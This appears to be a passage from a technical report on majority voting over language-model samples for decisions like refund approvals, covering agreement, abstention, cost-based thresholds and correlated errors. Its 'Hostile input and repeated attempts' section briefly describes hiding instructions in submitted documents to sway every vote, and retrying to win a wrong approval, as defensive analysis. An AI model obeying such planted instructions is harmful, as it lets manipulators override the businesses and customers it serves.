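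Reasoning may make agreement between samples less informative. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that on questions with no fixed list of options, reasoning cut the number of different answers to 43–65% of the number without reasoning, so the remaining errors were more likely to agree. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident samples, but none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model tested significantly beat a plain majority vote.

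Bahuguna found a likely reason why a model's confidence in its verdict helps so little here. In tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the model was typically just as confident in samples that disagreed with the majority, with odds of several hundred million to one for the letter it chose over any other. As in the earlier refund example, the finished chain of thought had all but settled the verdict. Confidence slightly separated right answers from wrong ones across different questions, but it couldn't be used to pick the right answer from several samples on the same question.

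In other tests, agreement was much more informative. In Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's medical tests, all five samples agreed 15.3% of the time when the majority answer was right, but only 0.7% of the time when it was wrong. If half of the majority answers were right, about 96% of unanimous answers would be right, but only 8% of questions would get one. In the radiology cases, the share of votes for the leading option predicted correctness fairly well for Gemini 3 Pro (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and GPT-5 (0.74), less well for Claude (0.67), and not significantly for GPT-4o (0.58).

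The measure should compare verdicts rather than wording. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* scored how closely GPT-4's repeated diagnostic answers resembled one another. For four of five prompts, right and wrong diagnoses had similar scores.

### What abstention gains and what it leaves undecided

With abstention, the software decides a case only if enough samples agree and otherwise passes it to a person. This can be useful even when agreement is an imperfect sign of correctness, provided that the software would be wrong more often on the cases it passes on than on the cases it decides.

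In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) tested this on six sets of research abstracts. Three models separately decided whether each abstract was relevant to a systematic review. The researchers compared a majority vote on every abstract with a rule that accepted a decision only if all three models agreed.

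| Set of abstracts | Accuracy, majority vote on all | Accuracy when all three agreed | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 92% | 96% | 21% |
| Meijboom | 72% | 81% | 43% |
| Menon | 84% | 96% | 39% |
| Measles | 90% | 94% | 18% |
| New set, 471 abstracts | 95% | 99% | 15% |
| New set, 2,499 abstracts | 92% | 98% | 18% |

The abstracts on which all the models agree are probably easier, so the two accuracy columns aren't directly comparable. The next table therefore compares abstention with passing on the same number of cases at random, as in the earlier HotpotQA comparison. It covers two of these sets and two of Ding's conditions, where the rule is to decide only when there is strong agreement.

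| Per 100 cases | Wrong if the software decides all | Wrong with abstention | Wrong if it passes on random cases | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, 2,499 set | 8 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 18 |
| Abstracts, Menon | 16 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought, GPQA | 42 | 17 | 25 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 52 | 37 | 40 | 23 |

In the set of 2,499 abstracts, the models disagreed on 18% of cases, and those cases contained about 80% of the majority vote's mistakes. For GPT-4.1, abstaining was hardly better than skipping cases at random. Claude's results on HotpotQA fall between these two.

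Models can unanimously exclude a relevant study, which is the most serious kind of mistake in screening. In the Menon set, the three models all agreed on 27 relevant studies, but excluded about four of them. A person would never see those four unless someone also checked a sample of the exclusions. As a safeguard, Hilkenmeier and colleagues have people screen 10–20% of the abstracts first, and use the models for the rest only if the models perform well enough on that sample.

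Deciding the leftover cases also takes staff time and money. At 10,000 refund requests a month, an 18% abstention rate leaves 1,800 for staff, including many of the hardest. Passing them to a larger model may not help. In Ding's simulation, sending uncertain questions to larger models, up to GPT-4.1, gave at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered everything. People may help more, because they are less likely to share the models' mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that groups combining people and AI made the most accurate diagnoses.

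Individual voters can also abstain. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a version of Condorcet's theorem in which each voter first learns from feedback how reliable it is, then votes only if it is sufficiently confident that it is right more than half the time. For example, a voter that starts with no information and gets three of five practice cases right can be 66% confident of this. It would vote if the required confidence were 50% but abstain if it were 75%.

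The theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each voter's reliability is the same for every case. Repeated samples from one model all have the same reliability, so this filter would keep all of them or none. A company could still apply the filter to types of case. If the refund agent has usually been wrong about damaged goods, it should pass those requests to a person, even if all its samples agree.

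### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A simple majority treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly approving a request costs 20 units and wrongly refusing one costs 1. If q is the probability that approval is right, the expected cost of approving is 20 × (1 − q) and the expected cost of refusing is q. Approving is cheaper if

20 × (1 − q) < q, or q > 20/21 ≈ 0.952

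The earlier formula for vote margins shows how many independent votes justify that much confidence. Written as odds that approval is right, it is

prior odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵈ

where p is the accuracy of one vote and d is the margin in favor of approval. The odds have to exceed 20. With even priors and p = 0.7, each extra vote multiplies the odds by 2.33. A margin of three gives odds of 12.7, or a probability of 0.927, which is too low. A margin of four gives odds of 29.6, or 0.967, which is enough.

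The required margin depends heavily on the accuracy of each vote and on how common good requests are:

| Accuracy of one vote | Margin if 10% of requests deserve approval | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With five votes, the margin can only be one, three or five, so requiring a margin of four means approval must be unanimous. The next table shows the cost per request of different rules at p = 0.7 and even priors.

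| Rule for approval | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 votes | 16.3% | 16.3% | 1.71 |
| At least 4 of 5 votes | 3.1% | 47.2% | 0.54 |
| All 5 votes | 0.2% | 83.2% | 0.44 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| At least 13 of 21 votes | 0.2% | 14.8% | 0.10 |

Approving requests by a simple majority of five votes leads to more than three times the loss of refusing every request. Requiring all five votes to agree is only slightly better than refusing everything, because five votes at this accuracy rarely provide enough evidence to approve. With 21 independent votes, the agent can approve most good requests safely.

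The agent can also pass a case to a person. If this adds a loss of 0.5 per case and the person always decides correctly, the agent should approve only when q is above 0.975, refuse when q is below 0.5, and pass the rest to the person. With five votes, it would approve if all five are for approval, refuse if most are against, and pass on requests with three or four votes for approval. The average loss falls from 0.44 to 0.31, but people have to decide 41% of the requests.

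These figures are only a first estimate, because the formula assumes that p is the same for every request. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard requests, even a 5–0 vote was right only 89% of the time, so five votes would never justify an approval at these costs.

Voting rules that treat votes unequally can also work without an exact calculation. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) used three models to label the parts of legal answers and compared four ways to combine the labels. The best one let a "red" label from any one model override the majority, and reached a score of 0.852.

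### Thresholds when models share errors

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much is gained by choosing a threshold from costs when votes aren't independent. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of approve-or-reject decision:

- whether evidence supports a claim;
- whether a mathematical solution is correct;
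- whether a program works;
- whether an answer is true or a common misconception.

They measured the cost of a rule as

share of good cases rejected + κ × share of bad cases approved

where κ combines the relative cost of a wrong approval with how common bad cases are. They used values of κ from 0.25 to 4. For each panel of models, they estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose a threshold, and measured the cost on the other half.

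| How the threshold was chosen | Average cost × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From the costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Choosing the threshold based on the costs provided 82% of the total improvement, and accounting for shared errors provided the rest. A company can therefore get most of the benefit with simple arithmetic if it knows how often its models wrongly approve and wrongly reject. The tests did not include a cost ratio as extreme as 20 to 1, where misjudging how often models make the same wrong approval could be more expensive.

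Shared errors also limit what a larger panel can achieve. In Li and Hai's model, each voter's judgment combines a part that all voters share with a part of its own, and adding voters averages out only the second part. If p is the accuracy of one voter and ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgments, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. For voters that are right 80% of the time, even an unlimited panel would then be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter.

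On these short yes-or-no judgments, samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, to two decimals. Paying for three samples and taking a majority vote was barely worthwhile, because it reduced the loss by only 0.001, on a scale where rejecting every case gives a loss of 1.

If models share more errors on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. For example, every model might approve a convincing fraud, while some reject a genuine but untidy claim. Li and Hai show that this reversal is possible in their model, which is a reason to test both moderate and very high thresholds on real cases.

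### Hostile input and repeated attempts

Some people will try to manipulate an agent, for example by hiding instructions to the model in a document they submit. The hidden text is in the input for every sample, so it can affect every vote. If it changes the verdict in 20% of samples, a majority vote over five samples reduces its success rate to about 6%, but if it changes the verdict in 60% of samples, the vote raises its success rate to 68%.

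*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, a majority vote resists a change to the input if most of its members resist it and give the same verdict. Panels of different models have proved more resistant than single models when judging other models' answers, since text that misleads one model may not mislead another. Voting can't replace checks on what the input contains or limits on what the agent may do.

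When an agent's decisions vary randomly, people can also get a wrong approval by retrying. If the agent wrongly approves a request 10% of the time, someone who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one approval. A majority vote over five samples reduces that chance to 0.9% per attempt and 8% over ten attempts. Voting doesn't protect against this if the agent usually approves the request, or if the person keeps rewording it until the agent usually approves it. Storing the first decision under the order number, as described earlier, prevents simple retries at almost no cost.

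### Conditions for using a vote

A vote is likely to improve a high-stakes decision under these conditions:

- **The samples often disagree.** MedGemma 27B gained 15 points on MIRAGE, where its answers had varied a lot. GPT-5 gained nothing on the 77 LSAT questions, where its five samples agreed 97% of the time.
- **The most frequent answer is usually right for that type of case.** GPT-4.1 was wrong on nearly half of the GPQA questions on which it agreed strongly, and more votes would not have changed those answers.
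- **The voters are accurate and make different mistakes.** Nine combinations of model and prompt beat the best of them by seven points on legal questions. The 15 models tested on Colombian law fell six points short of the best one.
- **No better single answer is available for the same money.** One answer from Gemini 3 Pro beat 20 votes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on radiology cases, and one long chain of thought beat five short ones on MIRAGE.
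- **The threshold reflects the costs.** This accounted for most of the improvement over a simple majority in Li and Hai's tests. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, a simple majority of five can be worse than refusing every request.
- **People have time for the cases that split the vote.** Leaving 18% of abstracts to people reduced the software's mistakes from about 8 to 1.6 per 100.
- **The input contains the facts and is hard to manipulate.** A vote can't supply a missing document, and planted text that changes most samples also changes the result.
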